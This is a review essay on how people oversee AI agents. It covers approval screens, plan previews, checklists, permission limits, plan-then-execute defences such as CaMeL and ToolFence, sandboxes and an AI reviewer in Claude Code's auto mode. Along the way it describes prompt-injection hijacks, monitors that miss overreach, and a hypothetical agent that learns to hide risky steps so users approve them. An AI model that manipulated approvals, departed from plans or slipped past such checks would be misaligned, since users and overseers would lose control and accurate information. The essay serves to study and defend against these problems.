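The developers began by setting limits, for example by listing things the agent must never delete. Many then worked out a plan with the agent and split the job into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent work, probably because small pieces finish quickly. In the interviews, they talked most about reviewing the result afterwards. When they noticed trouble during a run, their corrections often failed. One developer said he had to stop the agent, rewrite his instructions and start again.

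Planning together made the later review easier, but some developers let the plan replace part of that review. They assumed the agent had followed the plan, and judged its work by how good the plan looked. One said, "I just look at the plan", and added that he didn't care what the agent did in between. The measurements of plan adherence show how risky this assumption is. A developer who makes it also can't discover when the agent departs from the plan, because he only checks whether the plan matches what he wants, not whether the agent followed it.

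The developers also treated code that passed its tests as correct, skimmed the agent's summaries, and trusted the agent more on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". He was nearly a non-expert in that language, and his review resembles that of a layperson who finds a plan reassuring because nothing in it looks strange.

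Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary when there is too much to check. For some work they are reasonable. One developer let agents "run wild" on demonstrations he didn't intend to keep, while another read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. But developers can usually inspect a list of changes, run tests and go back to an earlier version. Someone whose agent is tidying an online photo account may be unable to do any of these, so relying on a later review instead of watching the agent work would be more dangerous for them.

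### Returning to the plan during the run

Some research systems let the user return to the plan while the agent is working. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes one, an open-source Microsoft prototype that can browse the web, run code and handle files. It combines a plan preview with live watching and permission prompts.

The agent first asks about anything it finds unclear, then writes a plan in plain language. The user can edit the steps directly or describe changes in a message, and nothing runs until they accept the plan. During the run, they can pause the agent or take over its browser. After each round of work, the lead model checks whether the plan still fits. If it decides the plan needs to change, the system returns to planning and asks the user to approve a new version.

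A separate check covers individual actions. The developers mark each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might be harmless or might place an order, so another AI model determines whether the click needs approval.

This design gives the user a say when the plan changes without asking them to approve every click. But an AI model still decides whether a change is big enough to need a new plan, and whether an ambiguous click needs approval. If the model misses a departure from the plan, the user may not be asked about it. Mozannar and colleagues hope that planning together will let people monitor the agent less closely afterwards, but monitoring it less closely is safe only while the agent follows the plan.

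The evaluation consisted of standard tasks, tests with simulated users, qualitative studies with real users, and security tests. On the standard tasks, user involvement was switched off and all actions were approved automatically, so those scores measure how well the agent works alone. The qualitative studies can show how people use the controls, but can't establish how many harmful steps people would catch.

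*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) goes further in mixing planning with execution. Its system puts the plan in a researcher's working document, where each step belongs to either the agent or the user. The agent stops when it reaches one of the user's steps. The user can run the plan one step at a time, correct a result before the next step uses it, or take over a step the agent has done badly. If the user changes a step so much that later ones no longer make sense, the system proposes replacements.

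In a literature search, for example, the agent might list topics, the user might pick a few papers, and the agent might then look for related ones. If the agent finds an interesting author, the user can rewrite the next step to focus on that author. If the user could approve the plan only once, at the start, they would have to think of this before seeing any results.

Feng and colleagues had 16 researchers use both Cocoa and an ordinary chat interface for tasks from their own projects. Participants found Cocoa easier to steer and about as easy to use. Seven researchers then used Cocoa in their own work for a week and valued being able to divide the steps between themselves and the agent.

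The participants had PhDs or were working towards them, and the tasks were in their own field. The study measured their experience of using the system, mainly through ratings and interviews, so it doesn't show whether laypeople would catch a dangerous step. The chat interface had no editable plan, so some of the benefit might come from having one at all, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, rather than from returning to it during the run.

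Other evidence supports involving people. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists Cocoa, Magentic-UI and the browser agent CowPilot as systems that performed better with human help than agents did alone. He and colleagues found that people could improve some results by correcting an agent's actions, though this increased the workload. But an agent that finishes more tasks with a person's help may still take harmful steps.

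### Who answers for an approved plan?

Asking users for approval can also shift blame onto them. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that users risk becoming "moral crumple zones". This is the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for a failure that others did more to cause, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

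Passi and Singh argue that to intervene usefully, a user has to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, and have real control over it. They say makers often provide the controls but neglect the knowledge and visibility a user needs to decide when to use them. An approval request then gives the user formal responsibility without the means to exercise it.

One example comes from a biology laboratory that was testing agents. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then combined those averages, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, this fly was close to the average, so the answer passed the test. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Someone who had approved the expected method in advance could not have foreseen the error, and checking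 only the final numbers would not have revealed it.

A full record of the run might reveal such a shortcut, but few users are likely to read one. In another of their examples, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart.

The objection is strongest when the plan left out the harmful step, or when only an expert could have recognised it. It is weaker when the plan clearly said "delete all photos" and the user had time to read it. Passi and Singh don't measure how often companies or courts blame users for what agents do, so the size of the problem is unknown. Passi also co-wrote the study of developers, so the two works aren't independent support for the same view.

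Removing the user's approval wouldn't solve the problem, because people have good reasons to want a say. Mozannar and colleagues argue that even much better agents will need people to settle ambiguities, and that being involved keeps people in control of their own affairs. The people who watched Operator were happy to let it fill in forms but wanted to make decisions about money themselves. Passi and Singh also say that users are necessary to oversight, but they want the organisations that make and deploy agents to share the responsibility and to give users the information, time and authority they need.

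Giving permission is different from accepting liability. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes oversight, which can stop an action, from governance, which makes an organisation answer for it. A company could require a user's approval before its agent deletes anything and still compensate the user if the agent deletes the wrong thing. Banks did something similar when they refunded customers who had typed their passwords into fake websites. Approval would then count as evidence of what the user wanted, but not as acceptance of every risk hidden in the plan.

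Article 14 of the EU AI Act places some of the duty on makers, who must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override or reverse its output, stop the system, and stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect these requirements to conflict with the shortcuts developers use to save time.

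An "approve" button might satisfy the requirement that a person can stop the system, but it does little to help them understand the system's limitations or notice abnormal behaviour. Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, so most people who let an agent tidy their photos or book their holidays can't rely on it.

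## What makes the consequential steps clear to a layperson?

An approval screen that quotes the user's instructions and states what the action would do can help people refuse harmful actions. In one experiment, people still approved 24% of an agent's harmful requests with this kind of screen, compared with 55% when the screen gave only a short description.

### Exact details and stated consequences

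In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. In one example from the paper, the user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, but the agent has filled the file with the raw invoice rows.

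Each person saw one of four screens. The table includes $G$, the gap between how often people approved harmless and harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful approved | Harmless approved | $G$ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.37 | 16 s |
| Also the exact file, recipient and other details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.47 | 23 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.55 | 39 s |
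| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.62 | 33 s |

Exact details helped, but they can't reveal a problem like the one in the invoice example, because the file name doesn't show what the file contains. The last screen shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. It doesn't flag this as breaking a rule, so the user has to compare the action with their own instruction, shown at the top of the screen. That comparison takes no technical knowledge.

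Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but this is uncertain because only 20 people used each screen. After adjusting for other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimate that stating the consequence lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

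The better screens also take longer to read. Someone who answered 50 requests a day at 33 seconds each would spend almost half an hour on them, so this much detail makes more sense for a few important steps than for all of them.

### Three studies of checking an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies in which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to make an agent's work easier to check. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, which records the agent's steps in text and screenshots.

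In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and checked the results. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it, and only three of those participants noticed. Many participants found the record long and repetitive, and some looked mainly at the final answer.

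For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays:

- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions, in order, as boxes joined by arrows.
- **Citation:** a written summary of the answer, with links to the screenshots that support it.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what the task required and a list of what the agent had assumed, for instance that a museum membership didn't need to cover guests.

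Participants then judged whether the agent's answers were correct.

| Display | Judged wrong answers correctly | Judged correct answers correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. But the participants' explanations also suggest why the flowchart did badly. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes the overall process easy to follow and hides mistakes within each step.

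The third study tested a new interface that put the requirements and assumptions next to the full record. Clicking a requirement took the user to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard record. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' $g$, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of the results:

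$$g = J \cdot \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}}{s}$$

$s$ is the standard deviation and $J$ is a correction factor for small samples, slightly below 1. For example, participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference is −41/62, or about −0.67 standard deviations, and multiplying by $J$ gives −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

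| Measure | Old | New | $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the old interface but accepted with the new one.

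These results are all tentative because they come from 12 people. The interval for accuracy includes both a medium-sized loss and a large gain, and the interval for time includes no effect. The intervals for time and confidence are also calculated as if each answer came from a different person, although one person could give several.

### What may carry over to plans

In the last two studies, participants reviewed completed runs. They could look at the agent's evidence, and in the third study they could also search the web for the right answer. Someone approving a plan, however, has no result to check yet.

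People's tendency to accept a wrong answer because the process looks reasonable could be a bigger problem with plans, since a plan describes only the process. People caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, the display most like an ordinary plan.

A list of requirements could carry over well to a plan, because the software can write it before the run. Assumptions are harder to list in advance, since the agent makes many of them only when it reaches a choice. The plan shouldn't include the ticks, because the agent hasn't met any of the requirements before the run. At most, the plan can describe how the agent will check them.

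### Marking the steps that can't be undone

The simplest change to a plan is to mark its irreversible steps, which people care about. In the study by Pochampally and colleagues, students regretted that the agent had sent an email without showing it to them first, even when they considered the task a success. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners also cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened.

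But neither study tested whether a mark helps people catch a harmful step. Research on security dialogs suggests that people get used to a highlight quickly. A plan that marks one step out of ten will probably keep a user's attention longer than a plan that marks eight.

### Dry runs and before-and-after comparisons

A dry run works out what an action would change without carrying it out, for example by listing the files a deletion would remove. A before-and-after comparison shows the current state next to the expected one. Both show the action's expected result, which a layperson is more likely to understand than a description of the action.

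But a long list of changes is hard to check. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Pista, a spreadsheet agent that pauses when it changes data or formulas, or when it makes a choice that affects later steps. If one formula fills 500 cells, Pista shows the formula, the cells it uses and the cells it fills, so the user can check one formula instead of 500 numbers. When the user changes a step, Pista redoes the later steps in a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

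Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one task with Pista and another with a basic version that made all its changes at once. They completed 53% of the subtasks with Pista and 50% with the basic version. They identified slightly more problems per session with Pista, 2.12 compared with 1.75, but that count includes problems the tool pointed out. With Pista, they also explained the agent's work in more detail and felt more in control.

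Better understanding therefore didn't lead to clearly better spreadsheets. One participant said they felt less need to be thorough because they trusted Pista more. Fifteen of the 16 participants used the branches, but only six used the feature that shows the formulas, which may be the most useful for catching mistakes. Pista also changes the spreadsheet directly and relies on the user being able to reverse the changes. It is a good model for reversible work, but it wouldn't help with sending an email or making a payment.

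A preview can also leave out an important difference between two outcomes. *Foresee* (2026), which describes a system that generates pictures of where a step will lead, points out that two drawings can look identical until the user tries to move one part. Similarly, an online photo album may look the same whether it contains the full-size originals or small compressed copies. To make the difference clear, the preview would have to state the size of the photos or show what happens when the user tries to print one.

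*From Control to Foresight* (2026) proposes having the agent simulate several possible courses of action and label each with its risks and trade-offs. This could help a user compare options, but a simulation is a forecast and can be wrong. If the agent doesn't know that a folder syncs with an online account, its simulation won't show that deleting the folder also deletes the online copies.

### Asking about unclear choices

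An agent can also pause and let the user choose when the request doesn't determine which option to take. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a web agent that does this for blind and low-vision people. If the user asks for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water and several flavours cost the same, Morae describes the flavours and lets the user pick. Before each step, the model checks whether anything is unclear, tries to resolve it from the request and the screen, and pauses if it can't.

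Ten blind and low-vision people compared Morae with two other agents. With Morae, they made an average of 4.03 choices that matched their preferences, compared with 2.98 with OpenAI's Operator. They also completed more tasks with Morae but took longer (129 seconds compared with 87).

Laypeople can answer questions like these because the answers depend on what they want. It is harder for the agent to know when to ask. In a separate test, human annotators considered 59.7% of Morae's pauses necessary, and Morae paused at 69.8% of the points where they thought it should. Most of the choices in the test were about preferences, so it doesn't show how well Morae would recognise a dangerous step.

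### Offering more than yes or no

A user who can only answer "yes" or "no" has to accept a detail they dislike or give up the whole action. Some people who tested Magentic-UI asked for a way to suggest something else. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also recommends showing alternatives at high-stakes points, but it is a position paper and doesn't test the idea.

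*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested a new design for permission requests. When an agent needs permission to email a file, the user can choose which files it may attach and who may receive them, instead of choosing between "Allow" and "Always Allow". In a study with 16 people, participants granted these limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones with the usual buttons, and 15 preferred the new design.

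The result shows that people will use narrower permissions when software offers them, but not that they choose the right limits. A standing permission that is too broad keeps causing harm after the user has forgotten it.

More options also give people more to read. When Virk and Liu added two alternatives under each step of an analysis, fewer people noticed that the AI had misread the request. Alternatives therefore make the most sense for the few steps where the choice has serious consequences.

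### Having the user predict what will happen

Before the user approves a deletion, the software could ask, "Where will your photos be after this step?" A user who answers "on my laptop and online" has misunderstood the plan, and the software can explain it before deleting anything. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a related method, in which users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation so that it doesn't sway them.

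There is little evidence yet about how well this works for agents. *Stop Pressing 1*, a poster by Sabri at the security conference DEF CON 34, describes a pilot in high school computer science classes. The pilot compares ordinary confirmation with two alternatives, asking students to predict what the agent will do and asking them questions the agent writes. The requests include hidden changes and misleading summaries, and the pilot also counts how often students object to harmless requests. The abstract gives no results.

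Sabouri and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which making people think before accepting AI advice reduced overreliance. But people preferred the easier designs, even though they did worse with them. If an agent's maker adds prediction questions, users may therefore make safer decisions but complain more.

### One plan, rewritten

Suppose a user asks an agent to move their photos from before 2020 online to free up space, and to share the holiday album with their family. An ordinary plan might look like this:

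1. Back up the older photos to the online account, adding storage if needed.
2. Verify the backup.
3. Remove the local copies.
4. Share the holiday album with the family.

Here is a version that uses the designs above, with invented details:

> **Your request:** "Move my photos from before 2020 online to free up space, and share the holiday album with my family."
>
> **Three steps need your decision**
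>
> 1. **Pay $3 a month for more online storage.** The photos need 96 GB, and you have 61 GB free.
> *Options: pay; move only the photos up to 2016, which fit; stop.*
> 2. **Permanently delete 8,412 photos from this laptop (view them).** The online copies will then be the only ones. This folder syncs with your account, so the agent will turn syncing off first to avoid deleting the online copies too.
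> *Options: delete after checking every copy; keep the photos on the laptop.*
> 3. **Let five people see 214 photos:** Anna, Tom, Grandma, Luis and Mark.
> *Options: share with all five; choose people; don't share.*
>
> The agent assumes that photos without a date should stay on the laptop.
>
> The agent won't delete anything else. If it runs out of space or a copy fails, it will stop and ask.
>
> The routine steps are copying the photos at full size and comparing each copy with the original.

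The request comes first so that the user can compare the plan with it, as on the best screen in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. The consequential steps follow, then the routine ones. This departs slightly from the order in which the work happens, and some people who tested the specification display got lost when it separated the facts from the process. Keeping the three decisions in the order they will happen should reduce that problem.

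The plan now gives a price, the reason for it and a free alternative in place of "adding storage if needed." The user no longer has to guess whether the agent will need more storage, and can avoid the cost without giving up the whole job.

"Remove the local copies" becomes "permanently delete 8,412 photos from this laptop", because "remove" could also mean moving them to the recycle bin. The number may reveal a mistake, for instance if the user thought they had about a thousand old photos. The next sentence gives the consequence, that only one set of copies will remain. The note about syncing adds a fact that a layperson may not know to ask about.

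"The family" becomes five names. Only the user knows that Mark left the family two years ago and is still in the contact group.

The assumption about undated photos shows the user a choice the agent would otherwise make without mentioning it. The user can also see from the limit what will happen if something goes wrong, which the ordinary plan doesn't specify. The limit also prohibits wiping an old backup to make room.

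No one has tested this version on users, and it is several times as long as the original. A user who reads only the three bold lines would still learn that the plan costs money, deletes photos and gives other people access to some of them. To write this version, the agent also has to count the photos, check the free space, look up the contact group and find out whether the folder syncs.

### Who decides which steps count

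The rewritten plan treats sharing an album as consequential and copying photos as routine. Someone has to decide which steps are consequential, and each candidate overlooks different things.

Developers can write fixed rules for which actions to flag, as Magentic-UI's developers did when they classed some actions as always irreversible. Such rules are predictable, and the agent can't persuade its way past them. But because they go by the type of action, they may miss the context. A rule could flag every deletion, including those of temporary files, but not a change to a setting that later causes the software to delete something.

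Users know what matters to them, so they could add their own rules, such as "always ask before sharing photos of my children". But they can't write a rule about a danger they have never heard of, such as deleting from a synced folder.

Another AI model could read the agent's record and choose the decisions that the user should check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on this task, using 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. Each model saw only what had happened before the objection and had to identify the decision that led to it. The models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means full agreement with the reference answer.

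The researchers also organised the record into groups of related actions and evidence. This helped most of the models, but the best score was still only 0.52. Finding the evidence was harder in longer sessions, where users most need help.

Sun and colleagues also added their method to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the plan included measures of both accuracy and recall without ranking them, and Codex asked the user which mattered more. In another, Codex switched to a backup method that changed how the experiment was randomised, and told the user about the change. Without the added method, Codex didn't raise the key problem in any of the five tasks. These cases show how such a check could work, but the researchers didn't test whether it helps users make better decisions.

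A cautious product could ask the user whenever the maker's rules, the user's rules or the second model flags a step. This would miss fewer dangers but interrupt users more often, and with too many interruptions they would go back to approving steps without reading them.

### When the agent labels its own risks

The easiest option for a maker is to have the agent, which has the most information about what it intends to do, mark the risky steps as it writes the plan. However, the misunderstanding that makes a step harmful can also keep the agent from marking it. For example, an agent that has no information that a folder syncs may plan an unsafe deletion and describe it as safe.

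Missing marks can make users worse off than having no marks at all, because people may read the unmarked steps less carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users catch 30% of harmful steps in a plan without marks. In a plan with marks, they catch 60% of the marked harmful steps and 10% of the unmarked ones. If the agent marks a share $m$ of the harmful steps, users catch

$$0.6m + 0.1(1 - m)$$

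of them. This is more than 30% only if $m$ is above 0.4. If the agent marks 70% of the harmful steps, users catch 45%. If it marks 20%, they catch only 20%, and the marks have done harm.

The ticks in the third Magentic-UI study had a similar weakness. The researchers added them by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. The ticks may be one reason people were more confident about the errors they missed.

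Training could make self-labelling worse. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if makers treat approvals as a sign of success, they may train agents to write confident plans that are easy to skim. An agent could then learn, without anyone intending it, to mark fewer steps because people refuse marked steps more often. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't report that any agent has learned to do it.

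An attacker could also control the labels. If an attacker hijacks the agent through text on a web page, the agent may describe a harmful step as routine or ask the user a reassuring question about the wrong detail. Sabri's pilot tests whether a compromised agent's questions can mislead the user.

Facts on the approval screen are more trustworthy when they don't come from the agent. Ordinary software can count the files, read the price from the checkout page and list the people in a contact group. In the design by Hossain and colleagues, a separate recorder tracks which files the agent used to make each new file, and it ignores the agent's description of its work. In a test without users, a monitor using these records detected 107 of 120 violations. It missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six.

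Hossain and colleagues warn that such a summary becomes another thing the user has to trust. Their participants saw only correct summaries, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice a wrong one. They recommend linking every statement to its evidence and marking any gaps. In the photo plan, if the software couldn't find out whether the folder syncs, the screen should show this next to the button that deletes the photos.

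## Can software hold an agent to the plan a user approved?

Software outside the model can hold an agent to parts of an approved plan by checking each action before it runs and refusing those the user didn't approve. If the plan is only text in the model's context, it doesn't bind the agent. These checks work well for details a program can compare exactly, such as a payee or an amount, but less well for a step like "delete files that are no longer needed".

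### One invoice, turned into limits

Suppose a user approves the plan "pay Harbour Plumbing's invoice of $240". The agent needs access to the user's bank account, and programs usually get such access through OAuth, a standard that lets the user permit whole types of action. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the bank can check only whether the agent may make transfers, not whether the amount and payee match what the user approved. A cap of $500 wouldn't help much, since the agent could still pay $499 to a stranger.

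Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe a tighter method. Before the agent starts, an AI model turns the user's request into permissions. It sees only the request and a trusted description of the tools, so text on a web page can't influence it. Each permission names a tool, fixes the important details and sets how often the agent may use it. An approved plan could serve as the starting point in the same way, if it is specific enough. For the invoice, the rule would be roughly:

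$$\text{allow} \iff \text{tool} = \text{send money} \,\wedge\, \text{payee} = \text{Harbour Plumbing} \,\wedge\, \text{amount} = 240 \,\wedge\, n = 0$$

Here $n$ is the number of payments the agent has already made under this permission. An ordinary program checks the rule before each payment, so no AI model has to judge whether the payment seems reasonable.

If the user does not know the plumber's account number, the software can require that the number come only from the invoice file the user named. The table shows what these limits would do in some invented situations.

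| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| An email tells the agent to use a new account number | Blocked |
| The agent tries to pay $2,400 | Blocked |
| The agent pays, loses track and tries to pay again | Blocked |
| The agent tries to delete the invoice after paying | Blocked |
| The user already paid this invoice last week | Allowed |
| The invoice is a forgery | Allowed |
| The payment leaves too little money for the rent | Allowed |
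| The agent puts a private detail in the payment reference | Allowed, unless the limits cover that field |

The blocked actions are all departures from the plan. Most of the harmful payments that get through are exactly what the user approved.

Some limits depend on a value nobody knows in advance. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, the user asks an agent to pay off a quarter of a credit card balance. Each online service works out which requests the task should lead to, and signs the values it returns so that the agent can't alter them. If the balance is $400, the agent can pay $100 but not $101.

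Sharma and colleagues tested this method on 100 tasks and on 634 actions that departed from them, such as payments to the wrong person. It blocked all 634. When the task descriptions were complete, all 100 tasks ran without further approval, including 44 that needed at least three actions. With the original wording, 29 tasks were too vague, and the software referred these back to the user. One was to add a colleague to "the necessary channels", with no channels named.

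The method assumes that the user has carefully reviewed every task before submitting it, which the experiments on approval give little reason to expect.

Someone also has to set the limits, and few laypeople could write them. An AI model can write them, but *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions a task needed and granted others that were unused or sensitive. Making the model more cautious would fix only the second mistake. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a manipulated request could lead to broader permissions than the user intended. One safeguard, used by a system called Progent, is to let a model draft the rules but require approval for any change that widens them (*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026).

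### Fixing the actions in advance

Another method, known as plan-then-execute, has the model plan the whole sequence of actions from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything written by strangers. The software then prevents changes to that plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends this pattern as a defence against prompt injection.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss. The agent plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third action or change the address, because the agent chose the actions and the address before opening the calendar. The entry can still change what the email says.

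CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, also protects the information that passes between the steps. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short computer program.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, extracts information from emails, files and web pages.
3. The software that runs the program records where each piece of information came from and who may read it.
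4. Before each action, fixed rules check these records. A rule might refuse a payment if the account number came from an untrusted source.

Such rules can also block legitimate tasks. The plumber's account number has to come from an invoice that somebody else wrote, so a strict rule against outside account numbers would stop the payment. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL and their own extension of it on 97 tasks that contained no attacks. Both systems blocked 17 of the tasks, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks.

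Their extension, CaMeLoT, examines the whole plan before the agent takes any action, so it can enforce an order. For the photo job, a rule could be:

$$\mathbf{A}[\neg\,\text{delete originals}\ \ \mathbf{U}\ \ \text{confirm copies}]$$

This means that on every path ($\mathbf{A}$) through the plan, the agent doesn't delete the originals until ($\mathbf{U}$) it has confirmed the copies. If some path breaks the rule, the software sends that path to the planning model for repair. This check would catch the plan that skips the confirmation, which the adherence scores couldn't distinguish from a harmless shortcut. It can't guarantee that the confirmation is thorough.

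In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans for a computer security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues designed the faults to go beyond what CaMeL's rules can express, so the result shows what CaMeLoT adds to CaMeL but not how often CaMeL fails in general.

Li and colleagues compared CaMeL with ToolFence, using the model Qwen3-max:

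| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded | Long, multi-step attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 76.3% |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0.0% | 29.4% |

The last column comes from a different set of tasks. CaMeL stopped the ordinary attacks but completed about a third fewer tasks. It was also much slower, with an overhead of 12.95× compared with 1.63× for ToolFence. ToolFence's developers ran this comparison, so an independent test might be less favourable to it. Even in their results, more than a quarter of the long attacks got through.

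Holding an agent to a plan doesn't have to make it less successful, and the executors that Oota and colleagues built often made agents more successful. But a plan fixed in advance can include only the alternatives its author thought of. If the online storage account fills up halfway through the photo job and the plan has no branch for that, the agent has to stop or fail.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and websites an agent can reach. Software can enforce these limits without interpreting the plan, so vague wording in the plan matters less. If the sandbox contains only the user's photo folder, the agent can't touch their tax records, regardless of how the plan is worded.

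But the agent can still delete every photo, because it needs access to the photos to do its job. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly points out that if the sandbox lets the agent send email at all, a hijacked agent can email private data to the wrong person.

A sandbox also takes work to maintain. Anthropic says that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything requiring access to the network or the main computer breaks the isolation. Claude Code now automates some of this work. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sandboxed commands can't reach the network by default. In auto mode, Claude lists the sites a command needs, a second AI model reviews the list, and the software allows access to those sites for that command only.

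### When the agent needs something outside the plan

Many tasks need a step that nobody planned. In one example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reply to an email and attach a file from an online drive. The agent may first have to search the drive, even if the original permissions don't cover searching. ToolFence sends such a request to a separate AI model, which can add the missing permission, while Sharma and colleagues' system asks the user.

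Some departures from the plan require no new permission. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that every action can pass its own check while the task as a whole grows beyond what the user authorised. An agent that may read the contact list and send email could respond to "tell the family about the album" by emailing every contact. The paper proposes requiring authorisation for changes to the agent's goals as well as for its individual actions.

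The outcome depends heavily on whether the software refuses an unplanned step or asks the user about it. In the earlier invented example of 100 runs with one harmful step each, 60 plans disclose the step and the user catches it in 30% of those. Without enforcement, the user stops 18 runs.

- If the software refuses every step outside the plan, it also stops the 40 runs with an undisclosed step, for a total of 58.
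- If it asks the user about those 40 steps, and the user again catches 30%, it stops only 12 of them, for a total of 30.

The user might do better than 30% when judging a single unexpected action instead of a whole plan, or worse if most such requests are harmless. Refusing everything also blocks useful changes, such as sending the photos in smaller batches. Both totals assume that the limits are exact enough for the software to recognise the harmful step as new. If the plan allows the agent to "free up space", wiping an old backup may count as permitted.

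### An AI model as the reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode relies mainly on an AI model to review actions. This now matters more to non-experts because Anthropic announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for several of its subscription plans.

The software first checks each action against the user's own rules, which can allow it, forbid it, or require a prompt. It then allows most actions that only read information and most edits to files in the agent's working folder. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewing model. As Anthropic described it in March, the review has two stages. The model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the first answer is to block, the model reviews the action again, reasoning step by step, and may change its answer.

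The reviewing model receives the user's messages, the agent's actions and a file of standing instructions for the project. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, so hostile text in them can't reach it directly. But without this information, it can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job the user never named, the reviewing model can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

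Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real cases of overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

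At these rates, if 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the check would block about 8 of them and 40 harmless ones, so most of its blocks would be false alarms. That is tolerable because a false alarm usually only makes the agent retry. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue.

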